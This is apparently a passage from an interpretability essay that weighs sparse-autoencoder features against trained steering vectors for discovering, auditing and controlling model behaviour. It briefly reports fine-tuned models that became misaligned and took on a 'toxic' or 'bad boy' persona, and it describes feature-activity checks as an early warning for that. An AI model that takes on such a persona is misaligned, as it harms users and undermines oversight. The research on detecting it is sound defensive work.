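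A feature's name can describe an edit correctly but mislead readers about its result. An auditor who read that a company had turned up "gender bias awareness" in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, would have had the wrong idea of how the model's behavior changed. The auditor would still have to test that behavior, as with any other edit. The name also depends on the particular dictionary the feature came from, so the company would have to keep a copy of that dictionary.

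Features seem more useful for auditing changes that someone else made or that nobody intended. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from aligned ones by the activity of the toxic persona feature, in some cases before the models' sampled answers showed any problem. They propose using such checks as an early-warning system. The checks only read the feature's activity, but steering is necessary to establish what that activity means. A feature whose activity rises after fine-tuning might be a harmless by-product, and the researchers had to add and subtract its direction to find out.

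### Are features needed only for discovery?

Once researchers have learned from a feature that a model is acting out a malicious character, they can describe the character, have a language model write examples with and without it, and train a vector on them. They then don't need the SAE, and the trained vector will probably steer better. This objection applies well beyond the persona study.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so knowing the labels should help. On the AxBench tests, trained vectors scored several times as high as SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues found that edits to hidden states worked better for some features and models than for others, and that simple prompts did better overall. Wang and colleagues removed emergent misalignment without steering a feature, by fine-tuning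 a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples.

The gap between feature steering and supervised methods may be smaller than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen's carefully chosen features came close to LoRA's published score. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* compares SAE features in GPT-2 with a dictionary that researchers built by hand for one simple task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The SAE features came close to the handmade ones at steering the model, though the handmade ones serve as the upper limit in that comparison. Coming close to a supervised method makes features convenient rather than necessary, mainly for a developer who already has a dictionary and wants to try out a hundred concepts in an afternoon.

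A better reply is that labelled examples are sometimes impossible to get. Marks argues that interpretability should be most useful where there are structural obstacles to collecting good data. In one such case, he and other researchers trained a classifier to recognize professions from biographies in which gender and profession always went together, so the data gave no way to tell the two apart. Their technique, SHIFT, removed the features that a person judged to be about gender, and the classifier became less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method, since features that merely respond to particular words would be enough to pass it.

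The objection is fair, but it concerns how hard the test was, and the reasoning still holds. If every available example of the target also contains the unwanted concept, averaging or training on those examples will not separate the two. An SAE is trained on general text, which may include examples of one without the other. But a developer can often get such examples by asking a language model for biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. The problem remains only where nobody can write or generate the missing examples, which must be rarer with current language models than it was in 2024.

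There are also other ways to discover what changed in a model. Some of the misaligned reasoning models in OpenAI's study described a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, so someone who read the transcripts might have arrived at the same idea. That works only when the model writes down what it is doing. A search through features doesn't depend on that, and it can find changes that no one thought to ask about.

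Of the four situations, the case for single features is strongest in discovery and in the part of auditing that tests what a discovered feature does. Mixed vectors and the need for precision are reasons to try features alongside a trained vector, with the same side-effect tests for both. None of these studies shows that single features are necessary for routine control of a behavior the developer can already describe.
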